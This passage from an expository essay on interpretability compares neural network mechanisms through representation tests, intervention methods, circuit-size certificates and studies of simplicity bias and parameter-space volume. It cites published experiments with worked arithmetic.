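3. Do the same for the second network, and add 1 to s if it is at least as close to its own variant as to the first network.

The distance between two networks depends on how well a linear map can predict each one's activations from the other's. The final score is

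Congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks are indistinguishable, each check succeeds about half the time, so s/n and the score are both close to 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. With 100 repetitions, 52 and 49 successes give a score of 0.99, while 98 and 97 give 0.05.

Adding the two counts can hide a difference between the networks. If the first check always succeeds and the second always fails, the score is also 1, even though the networks are easy to tell apart. This could happen if the first network's variants are nearly identical and the second's are scattered widely around them. Reporting the counts separately would reveal the difference.

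Sun and Toneva calibrated the test on a task where they knew the algorithms. A network had to detect whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand. Four sort the list first and differ in what they do next, such as checking that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount or that odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for duplicates without sorting. One of these replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list and checks whether any two counts are equal.

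They converted each solution into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, with two to six layers and very different widths. To preserve the algorithm, the training required interventions on a variant's internal parts to have the same effects as in the original. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

Congruity was high between networks with the same solution. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting solutions and 0.01 between these and the other two. The intermediate score makes sense because the sorting solutions share only their first step. These scores are good evidence that the test can distinguish algorithms even when architectures differ greatly, at least when researchers can generate varied implementations of each algorithm.

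Sun and Toneva created the variants of GPT-2 and Pythia differently. These models had to complete a sentence with the name that appears only once. For attention heads outside the circuit for this task, Sun and Toneva replaced the outputs with those from a sentence in which the names had swapped places. They made ten variants of each model and compared activations on 200 sentences. Congruity was high among variants of the same model and low between the GPT-2 and Pythia variants.

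This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the small and medium versions of GPT-2 and a different one in the Pythia models. But some pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why. Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret outside the calibration task. When Sun and Toneva compared how GPT-2 predicts the next word in ordinary text with how it identifies parts of speech, the score was 0.48, slightly higher than the average score among the four sorting solutions.

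Their theory also supports some conclusions better than others. In simplified form, one of their bounds is

d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + slack

Here d_interp is the distance between the sets of networks that implement the two algorithms, κ₁ and κ₂ measure how varied each set is, and d_repr is the distance between the two networks' representations. The slack covers differences in output and imperfections in the representations. Similar representations are therefore strong evidence of similar algorithms only if each algorithm has few different implementations. A second bound implies that the algorithms differ if the distance between representations is large, provided that the slack is small and that small changes in a circuit cannot cause large changes in its representation.

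Congruity requires knowing which components are unimportant, but not a description of the algorithm. If a network has no unimportant components, its variants are identical to it. Ties count as successes, so even two exact copies of such a network would score 0. This applies to networks A and B, since neither has an unimportant unit.

Sun and Toneva argue that finding unimportant components is much easier than finding a minimal circuit, because researchers can test components one at a time. But if two components can each compensate for the other's loss, both may appear unimportant, and altering them together could change the algorithm the variants were supposed to preserve. The choice of alterations also determines how detailed the comparison is, so researchers who alter different components may reach different conclusions about the same pair of networks.

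## Intervention tests and what they can establish

To find out what a network does, researchers change something inside it and observe how its output changes. Similarity scores and stitching can compare two networks without revealing what either one does. Intervening also guards against mistaking a by-product for a cause. In one case, attention heads predicted which rule a network would use to form questions but had no detectable role in applying it.

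### Changing one part at a time

In the name task on which researchers compared GPT-2 and Pythia, the correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". A researcher who suspects that a particular attention head helps the model produce this answer can test that idea in three ways.

*Ablation* removes the head's contribution by replacing its output with another value, commonly zero, the head's average output over many prompts, or a random value. These choices can give different results. If a head outputs 5 on every prompt and later layers rely on that constant, setting it to zero will damage the model, even though the head carries no information about names. Replacing its output with the average, which is also 5, changes nothing.

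*Activation patching* usually takes the replacement from another run of the same model. A good donor prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the answer is John. It differs from the original prompt only in the repeated name, so patching doesn't change how the head handles grammar or the store setting.

An *interchange intervention* uses patching to test a prediction. If a set of heads carries the answer, giving those heads their donor values should make the model prefer John to Mary. He and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 small, exchanging the heads' outputs at the last word of the prompt. The best single head switched the answer on only 7% of prompt pairs, so testing one head at a time and counting switched answers would have shown almost no effect. The best pair switched the answer on 47% of prompt pairs, and the best set of three did so on 90.5%.

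### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* extends this idea from a set of components to a whole algorithm. An algorithm for the name task could work in two steps:

1. Set a variable V to "first" if the giver is the first person named, and to "second" otherwise.
2. Output the other person's name.

The algorithm describes a network if some map links the network's internal states to the algorithm's variable V so that corresponding interventions have the same effect. If V is forced to "first" and the corresponding change is made inside the network, the algorithm and the network should give the same answer. The full definition requires this for every allowed intervention. In practice, researchers sample pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interventions after which the two answers match.

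Early work looked for each variable in its own set of neurons. But a variable may be spread across many neurons, so a later method, distributed alignment search, trains an invertible map φ that describes the activations in new coordinates. The researcher exchanges some of these coordinates and converts the result back:

h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_base), with V's coordinates taken from φ(h_donor))

For example, Network A holds x₁ and x₂ in separate hidden units and adds them at the output. We can test it against the algorithm "compute the sum, then output it" using the map φ(h) = (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂). The map takes the base input (3, 1) to (4, 2) and the donor input (5, 2) to (7, 3). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the donor's gives (7, 2), which converts back to hidden values of 4.5 and 2.5. The network then outputs 7, as the algorithm does when its sum is replaced in the same way.

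The match is perfect for every pair of inputs, even though network A has not added anything at this layer. So even a simple linear map can find a variable before the network computes it.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers often write as if a network had one correct mechanistic explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* tested whether the usual criteria identify just one explanation, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is "either input, but not both". Another is "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

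Starting from the network, the study ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. It then found 45,543 ways to read the units in these circuits as logic gates consistent with their activations, an average of 535.8 per circuit. The study also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where interchange interventions matched an algorithm perfectly. It found 159, including at least one for each algorithm.

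The problem grew with the size of the network. The table gives the median number of explanations when the study repeated the search on newly trained networks.

| Units in each hidden layer | Starting from circuits | Starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match when the search started from algorithms, and none had exactly one reading when it started from circuits. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In the study's larger network, which was trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' output.

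Some of these explanations differ only slightly. For example, adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit can produce a second perfect circuit. But according to the study, most are incompatible, because they propose different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. One proposed remedy is to require researchers to show that the parts they leave out have no effect, which interchange interventions do not normally require.

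*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restricting the forms an explanation can take if there are too many. If the network contains several pathways that are each sufficient, the paper recommends using more targeted interventions.

### Maps that do the work themselves

Restricting the form of an explanation turns out to be essential. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

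1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions roughly explain why this works. Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input, compute what the algorithm would output after the intervention, and select activations that make the network produce that output. The map itself computes the algorithm, so the network only has to be able to produce the right output.

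The second assumption almost always holds for transformers with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in principle, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. The theorem covers only interventions that use values actual inputs can produce. Researchers normally use interventions of this kind.

An existence theorem does not show that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues also trained maps. They tried to align the two-step algorithm for the name task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. With a flexible non-linear map, models with random weights reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, even though they could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues could also align the algorithm with the two smallest models, which did not learn the task even after full training.

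These maps had partly memorised the names. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard. Running the whole procedure on a network with random weights is another, and "The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability" recommends it for interpretability methods in general.

In the 410-million-parameter model, the accuracy of linear maps rose at roughly the same time as the model's own, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to see this as support for the hypothesis that networks encode information linearly, but say they cannot justify the inference formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may do part of the task.

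The choice of map can even change where a variable seems to be. On another task, a small network had to decide whether the inputs were the same in both pairs or different in both. With linear maps, the variables for the two comparisons seemed much harder to find by the third layer. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Linear maps make the test more informative, but using them means assuming something about how the network stores information.

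### Parts that can be removed in any combination

Another way to exclude empty explanations is to require more interventions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original weights. For each input, a few components should be enough to reproduce the output.

If that were the only requirement, a lookup table would satisfy it. For every training input x, one could invent a component θ_x that gives the right output on x and declare it irrelevant to every other input. These components would reproduce the network's behaviour perfectly without explaining anything about it, and one could construct them without looking at the network's weights.

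Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that one can remove any combination of the components a network does not need for an input. If the set S₁ explains the output on x₁ and S₂ explains the output on x₂, the union of the two sets must give approximately the right output on both inputs. A lookup table generally fails this test, because the component for x₂ interferes when the network processes x₁. Passing the test means that explanations of single inputs combine into an explanation of the network's behaviour on many inputs.

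They applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters and searched for the most damaging combinations of components to remove. The result was only partly robust. Removing supposedly unimportant components shifted the model's predictions by 0.83 after 20 search steps and by 40.2 after 320 steps, on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

It is also unclear how robust an explanation should be to the removal of components. If the requirement is too weak, explanations of single inputs will not combine, but if it is too strict, it can exclude explanations that seem correct, because a search for failures can exploit random noise in idle parts of the network. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest basing the requirement on which components researchers are likely to remove in practice. They also note that one network could have many descriptions, from short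 and rough to long and exact. Even a decomposition that passed every test would be the network's true mechanism only if networks of this size have one, which they acknowledge is a philosophical assumption.

### One network with many explanations, or many networks

The 45,543 interpretations counted in the XOR case all describe a single network with fixed weights, and the tests are too weak to distinguish between them. Retraining experiments concern a separate problem, which is that a task constrains training so loosely that many different networks fit it.

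The two problems are easy to confuse. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit in a network and a different circuit in a copy trained from another seed. If both networks contain both circuits, the networks may not differ at all, and the search may have found a different one each time. To show that training produced different mechanisms, the researcher needs a property that has only one value for each network.

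He and colleagues use the size of the smallest set of components that carries the answer. Several sets may tie for smallest, but the size is still a single number.

### The price of a certificate

Interventions use a finite sample of prompts, so they can support a false claim about a network by chance, even when the claim is well defined. He and colleagues worked out when an experiment can establish such a claim and how many trials it needs. They define a *certificate* as a rule for deciding when to stop and assert the claim. If the claim is false, the probability that the rule asserts it must be at most α, however long the experiment runs.

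The number of trials depends on how easily the experiment can distinguish the real mechanism θ from mechanisms θ′ that would make the claim false. Suppose the experimenter can choose between several kinds of trial, and spends a fraction w_a of the trials on kind a. The *information distance* is

D* = max over w of min over θ′ of Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

P_θ^a is the distribution of results that mechanism θ gives in trials of kind a. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence an average trial provides for θ over θ′. D* is therefore the evidence per trial against the falsifying mechanism that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials in the best way. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, since mechanisms that falsify the claim may come arbitrarily close to θ.)

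If D* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim, as with the recurrent network and its feed-forward twin when an experiment compares only their outputs at the chosen delay. If D* is positive, certification is possible, and a certificate that is sure to succeed eventually needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D* trials

The best procedures approach this minimum as α becomes very small.

For example, suppose we want to certify, with α = 0.05, that exchanging a set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time, and the real rate is 94%. Then

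D* = 0.94 log(0.94/0.90) + 0.06 log(0.06/0.10) ≈ 0.0102

Since log(20) is about 3.0, the minimum is about 293 trials. If the real rate is 91%, the minimum rises to about 5,230, because the number of trials needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance between the real rate and the threshold. The practical method that He and colleagues recommend took a median of about 1,280 trials in the first case and 22,500 in the second.

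The usual method, estimating a success rate from a fixed batch of prompts, is less reliable. He and colleagues tested it on six language models, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted 38% of these claims with 100 prompts and still accepted 16% with 2,000.

They also tested certificates on seven newer language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits. Three models from one family recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set had two heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and three in the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models. In the 0.5-billion-parameter model, it took 100 interventions to show that three heads were enough, since one successful set proves the claim, and about 114,000 to show that two were not, since every pair had to fail.

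A certificate protects against an unlucky sample but not against a test that is too easy to pass. He and colleagues point out that their method also works for subspaces found by training. The method would therefore quickly certify that a flexible non-linear map matches an algorithm to a random network, as long as the test uses names the map has learned. We would learn almost nothing about the network from that result, even though it would be true.

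### Circuit sizes in equally accurate networks

To compare networks trained on the same task, He and colleagues defined the circuit size as

M_τ = the number of components in the smallest set S with μ_S > τ

where μ_S is the success rate when they exchange the components in S, and τ is a threshold.

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of ones so far in a binary sequence was odd or even. Each network read the beginnings of two sequences separately. They then copied the values of some hidden units from one run into the other and let the network continue. An intervention succeeded if the output was right for the sequence that supplied the copied values.

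All 30 networks were 100% accurate. With a threshold of 0.9, the smallest sufficient set had two units in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in one. These sizes are exact because He and colleagues calculated the success rate for every set of units in all 512 possible situations.

They repeated the analysis on the name task with GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random seeds. All six models were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate. The table gives the best success rates among each model's 14 most influential heads and the circuit sizes that follow from them.

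| Model | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at τ = 0.90 | Size at τ = 0.95 | Size at τ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 | 3 |

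GPT-2 small needs more heads at every threshold shown, but it also had a different training recipe. The five seeds are a cleaner comparison, and whether their circuit sizes differ depends on the threshold. At 0.90 they all need the same number of heads, and likewise at 0.98, but at 0.95 three seeds need two heads and two need three. The success rate of the best pair of heads varies gradually across the seeds, from 90.5% to 97.5%, and the 0.95 threshold divides that range into two circuit sizes.

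Circuit size can also change during training while accuracy barely changes. At a threshold of 0.95, the circuit in one of these models grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two, while accuracy stayed above 97%.

The heads' locations are another reason to see the five seeds as similar. In each seed, the sufficient pair at the lowest threshold has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10. A head's position within its layer is arbitrary, like the order of hidden units.

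### Why a circuit size is not an algorithm

Two networks can follow the same algorithm with circuits of different sizes. Suppose one network tracks odd and even in a single unit, while another keeps three copies and takes a majority vote. Exchanging one unit is enough to change the tracked value in the first network, but the second needs two. Both update the same variable in the same way. The 30 recurrent networks may differ in just this respect, since the test finds the same variable in all of them.

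Networks with the same circuit size can also use different algorithms. He and colleagues exchanged heads only at the last word of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer. Two models could identify the repeated name in different ways at earlier words and still have equal circuit sizes, if each then passed the result through two heads at the last word.

The choice of donor prompts also leaves open what the heads carry. Because the two prompts contain the same names in the same order, the heads could be carrying either the name John or an instruction to output the second name. In either case, the model should switch to John. A donor prompt with new names, such as one in which Anna and Tom go to the store and Anna gives a drink to Tom, would distinguish these possibilities. Heads that carry the name should make the model favour Tom, while heads that carry the instruction should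 still make it choose John.

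## How much parameter space a solution occupies

When training leaves several solutions open, the one a run reaches may depend on how much parameter space each kind occupies. If one kind fills far more of the low-loss region than another, a run that starts from random weights seems more likely to end up there. In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues called this the *volume hypothesis*. They wanted to explain why networks do well on new data, but the same reasoning could apply to mechanisms that perform equally well on all inputs.

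### From weights to functions

The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's weights to the function that the network then computes. Some functions have far more settings than others. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, write the probability that random weights compute a function f as

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the distribution of the starting weights, and the bracket is 1 if the network N(θ) computes f and 0 otherwise. P(f) is therefore f's share of parameter space, counting regions more heavily if training is more likely to start there.

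The model f(x) = abx shows how unequal these shares can be. Draw a and b uniformly from −1 to 1. Their product is small whenever either of them is small, and for t between 0 and 1

P(|ab| < t) = t(1 − ln t)

The probability that |ab| is below 0.1 is therefore 0.1(1 + ln 10), or about 0.33. The probability that it is between 0.5 and 0.6, an equally wide range, is only about 0.06. With a single weight, f(x) = cx, both probabilities would be 0.1. The second weight adds no new functions, but it makes nearly flat lines more than five times as common as the steeper ones. With a third weight, f(x) = abcx, the probabilities become 0.60 and 0.02.

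### Why simple functions get more room

In larger networks, the functions with the largest shares tend to be simple. The standard measure here is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K(f), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a full description of f. A short argument links it to P(f):

1. At most 1/P(f) functions can be as probable as f, because probabilities add up to 1.
2. If we list all functions from the most to the least probable, we can therefore write down f's position in about log₂(1/P(f)) bits.
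3. A program can recover f from this position if it also contains a description of the network and its starting distribution. That description takes some number of bits, b, which is the same for every f.
4. So K(f) is at most about log₂(1/P(f)) + b, which means that P(f) is at most about 2^(−K(f)+b).

This limit is informative only if b is small compared with the complexity of the functions in question. For standard architectures it usually is, since a few lines of code specify them. The limit is also one-sided, so a complex function must be rare but a simple one need not be common. And because no program can compute K(f) in general, researchers replace it with a computable estimate and fit the slope:

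P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f.

Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis reported this exponential pattern in 2018 for ReLU networks that compute *Boolean functions*, which map a list of zeros and ones to a single zero or one. With seven inputs there are 2⁷ = 128 possible lists, so a string of 128 bits specifies each function, and there are 2¹²⁸ functions (about 3 × 10³⁸). They estimated each function's complexity by how far a standard compression method can shorten its string.

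That study could not show that the bias towards simple functions causes good generalisation, because the researchers had no way to weaken it. Mingard and colleagues weakened it in networks of tanh units by giving the starting weights a large spread, which makes small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. They trained ten-layer networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test. Networks with a spread of 1 learned simple targets well, while those with a spread of 8 did significantly worse on the same targets. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

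Even the networks with a spread of 8 had what looks like a strong bias, since the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. It was too weak because complex functions are so numerous. About 2^K functions have complexity K, so their combined probability grows roughly as

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1−a)K)

If a = 1, the two factors cancel and random weights produce functions of every level of complexity about equally often. If a = 0.8, the combined probability grows by a factor of 1,024 with every additional 50 bits of complexity, so nearly all random networks compute complicated functions.

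In the doctoral thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) reports that a function's probability is roughly proportional to one over its rank, a pattern called Zipf's law. For the 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions, this would give the most common function a probability of about 1.1% and the thousandth most common about 0.001%. Mingard also argues that learning efficiently requires a distribution of this kind.

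Which functions count as simple depends on the architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) repeated Chiang and colleagues' experiment, in which random weights that happened to fit the training data also did well on test data. The result held when they changed the loss function, but disappeared when they replaced the network with one they had designed without a bias towards simple functions. They conclude that the important factor is how the weights parametrise functions, and that "loss landscape" is a slightly misleading name for it.

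A preference for simple functions helps only if the target is simple. Averaged over every possible target, a biased learner and an unbiased one do equally badly, so Mingard and colleagues attribute much of the networks' ability to generalise to structure in the data. When they replaced a quarter or half of the labels on handwritten digits with wrong ones, the strongly biased networks lost some of their advantage. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, object on similar grounds to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a region of weights "generalises well" depends on the data the network is applied to, so generalising well is not a property of the region itself. They see the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of simplicity bias.

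### From random weights to trained ones

P(f) describes untrained networks. It predicts the outcome of training only if training chooses among the functions that fit the data roughly in proportion to P(f). The probability of ending with f after training on a set S would then be

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise

where P(S) is the probability that random weights fit S. This is the *posterior* of Bayesian statistics, with P(f) as the prior.

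In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (2021), Mingard, Valle-Pérez, Skalse and Louis compared this posterior with the functions that gradient descent reached. The two roughly agreed for many datasets and architectures. The later work on Boolean functions supports the same conclusion by a different calculation. A function that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For m = 64, this is about 4% if ε is 5%, but less than one in a million if ε is 20%. Mingard and colleagues multiplied these probabilities by the prior over complexity. The result agreed well with the complexity of the functions learned in 1,000 training runs, for several targets and training set sizes.

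This is good evidence about broad classes of functions but weaker evidence about how functions with similar P(f) rank. P(f) varies over dozens of orders of magnitude, so a tenfold error would hardly be visible on that scale, but it could reverse the order of two solutions.

Gradient descent and Bayesian sampling give exactly the same probabilities in the earlier model w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, trained on pairs of equal numbers, if both weights start as independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero. Gradient descent moves the sum of the weights to 1 and keeps their difference fixed, so the distribution of the difference stays the same. Bayesian sampling selects only the draws with a sum of 1. This also leaves the distribution of the difference unchanged, because the sum and difference are independent.

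Gradient descent and random sampling no longer agree when weights multiply. In the model f(x) = abx with a target slope of 1, gradient descent with very small steps keeps a² − b² at its starting value. If a and b start as standard normal variables, a² − b² lies between −1 and 1 in about 59% of runs. Among random draws whose slope is almost exactly 1, the share is about 40%. Both procedures find the same function, but gradient descent more often finds weights of similar magnitude.

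Mingard finds a similar limit in real architectures. Stochastic gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks, but not in networks that substantially change their internal features during training.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think that training real networks probably doesn't sample exactly from the Bayesian posterior. One reason is that gradient descent moves fastest along the steepest directions, so its runs end up less spread out in those directions than posterior samples would be. They find it more plausible that training reaches each basin in proportion to its size, even though it may distort the probabilities inside the basin. By "basin" they mean every set of weights from which training flows into a given low-loss region. If training has no randomness, this weaker claim is true by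 definition, because the chance of reaching a region is the size of its basin. The claim is therefore interesting only if large basins tend to belong to large low-loss regions, which would have to be measured.

### Training by guessing

The most direct test of the volume hypothesis, *guess and check*, replaces gradient descent with drawing random weights until one setting fits the training data. Only P(f) determines how often each function is drawn, so any success on new data must come from the architecture and the distribution of the weights.

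Chiang and colleagues found that networks found by guessing weights generalised about as well as those trained by gradient descent. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed this result partly to the choice of initialisation and how the experiment normalised the loss. In their own comparison, gradient descent generalised better, and widening the network improved gradient descent but not guessing.

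Guessing has the advantage that its success rate is an estimate of P(S), the volume of all perfect fits. That rate also limits the error on new data. Leaving out small corrections, the error rate after fitting m examples is at most about

ln(1/P(S)) / m

If random weights fit 1,000 examples with probability P(S) = 10⁻⁵⁰, the limit is 115/1,000, or about 12%. If they fit no better than coin flips, P(S) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and the limit is 69%, which is higher than the 50% error rate expected from guessing between two classes.

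The same arithmetic makes large experiments impossible. A random function fits 32 examples from two classes about once in 4.3 billion attempts. Networks fit the examples more often than random functions do, but Peleg and Hein still used no more than 32.

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, avoided the cost by proving results about a simpler problem. The learner has to reconstruct a table of numbers from a few measurements, knowing only that the table has low rank, which means that a few basic patterns generate all its rows. The learner represents the table as a product of weight matrices, so the model is a network with a width and a depth. They proved two opposite results:

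- As width grows, guess and check gets worse until fitting the data helps no more than ignoring it. This covers linear units and others with a similar symmetry, such as tanh.
- As depth grows, guess and check improves until it is perfect. This covers linear units whose weights come from a normal distribution, rescaled so that the product keeps a constant size.

Gradient descent does well on such problems, so volume alone cannot explain its success in the wide case. Intuitively, depth helps because a product of many random matrices tends to have one dominant direction, much as a product of three random numbers is more often close to zero than a product of two.

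The *Wang–Landau algorithm*, a method from physics, can measure volumes too small to find by random guessing. It takes a random walk through weight space, and each time it visits a combination of training and test accuracy, it lowers the chance of returning to that combination. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how much of weight space produces each one. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied the algorithm to a small network that separated points on a spiral. Most of the volume with zero training error belonged to networks with high test accuracy, especially in deeper networks. Yang and colleagues reported similar results on more tasks in 2026, although the advantage vanished in one of their examples when the network was wide enough.

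Pakman and colleagues suspected that these results conflict with Peleg and Hein's because the experiments used different amounts of data. They studied networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each set to −1 or 1, and trained them on 30, 300 or 600 images. The table shows percent test accuracy for their basic network. "Random" is the most common accuracy among all weight settings that fit the training images.

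| Training images | Digits, random | Digits, gradient descent | Clothing, random | Clothing, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 31.7 | 58.8 |
| 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 62.1 | 76.5 |
| 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 67.3 | 76.4 |

The gap narrows with more data in this comparison and most of their others. They conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

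I would not call the dispute settled on this evidence, though.

With 600 images, which is still a small dataset, gradient descent beat random sampling by 5 to 14 percentage points in every comparison. On digits, the basic network's error under random sampling was 1.7 times its error under gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times with 600, so gradient descent's relative advantage grew. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

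### Measuring the region around one network

Another approach is to start from a trained network and measure the volume of the low-loss region around it. Researchers pick random directions in weight space and record the distance r that the weights can move in each direction before the loss exceeds a threshold. In a network with N weights, the region's volume is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions.

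The exponent makes this average hard to estimate. With 10,000 weights, increasing the radius by 1% multiplies the volume by about 10⁴³. The longest sampled radius therefore dominates the estimate, and a sample usually misses the rare directions that contribute most to the volume. Scherlis and Belrose calculate that the basic method typically underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by sampling flat directions more often, but do not know how accurate the new estimates are.

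They also defined the region by nearly the same output probabilities as the original network, rather than by low loss. For a Pythia language model with 31 million parameters, they estimate that random starting weights would land in this region about 1 time in 10^360,000,000. Such estimates are useful only for comparisons. For example, they compared a normally trained image classifier with one trained to do well on its training data and badly on a second set of images. By the end of training, the second classifier's region was smaller, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The regions for the language model and the classifiers also tended to shrink during training.

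These sabotaged networks are a weak test. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) compared ordinary networks with networks trained on additional correct data. On handwritten digits, a network trained on all 60,000 images reached 97.7% test accuracy, against 67.5% for one trained on 60. Both fit the 60 images, but when the loss was measured on those images alone, the less accurate network occupied the larger region. A larger region therefore does not necessarily mean a better solution, though volume can explain why training on 60 images does not find the better network.

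The pattern held for several image datasets. It failed for modular arithmetic and for separating points on a spiral, where training with enough data found networks with smaller regions than some of the alternatives. Fan and colleagues reply that the hypothesis concerns total volume, and that many small regions may have more volume together than a few large ones. That is correct, but it means this kind of test can't refute the hypothesis until somebody can count the regions.

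Modular arithmetic also provides a case where the mechanism probably changes during training. In *grokking*, a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later, and earlier research suggests that it first memorises the examples and then builds a circuit for the arithmetic. Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. Training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the region around the network shrank steadily. They suggest that training finds the memorising solution first because it occupies a larger region. If so, something other than volume must drive the network to the smaller region.

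### The learning coefficient

*Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades, asks how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter. Let V(c) be the volume of weights near a solution whose loss is within c of the minimum. For small c,

V(c) ∝ c^λ

up to factors that change more slowly. The exponent λ is the *local learning coefficient*. With one weight and a loss of w², the tolerance c allows weights up to √c, so λ is ½. With a loss of w⁴, the valley floor is flatter and λ is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. If the loss rises quadratically in every direction, λ is half the number of weights, which is the maximum.

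Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain how this coefficient affects the choice between solutions in Bayesian inference. After n examples, the posterior probability of a region is proportional to the average of exp(−nL) over it. This factor suppresses any weights whose loss is more than about 1/n above the minimum, so what remains is roughly e^(−nL) × V(1/n), or e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the *free energy*:

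F = nL + λ log n + smaller terms

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but λ is 10 for the first and 12 for the second. After 10,000 examples, the odds in favour of the first are 10,000² to 1, or 10⁸ to 1.

A small difference in loss can eventually reverse this. If the second solution's loss is lower by 0.001, its advantage grows as 0.001n, while the first solution's advantage grows only as 2 log n:

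| Examples | Second solution's advantage, 0.001n | First solution's advantage, 2 log n | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 18.4 | First, by about 4,500 to 1 |
| 19,800 | 19.8 | 19.8 | Neither |
| 100,000 | 100 | 23.0 | Second, by about 10³³ to 1 |

The smaller terms can shift these odds, and the formula describes how Bayesian inference changes with more data, rather than how gradient descent progresses. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this difference but cite evidence of a similar progression in training. Liam Carroll and colleagues trained transformers to infer a linear relationship from examples in their input. The networks first approached a solution that generalised, then settled on one that memorised the relationships in the training data. The estimated coefficient was lower for the generalising solution.

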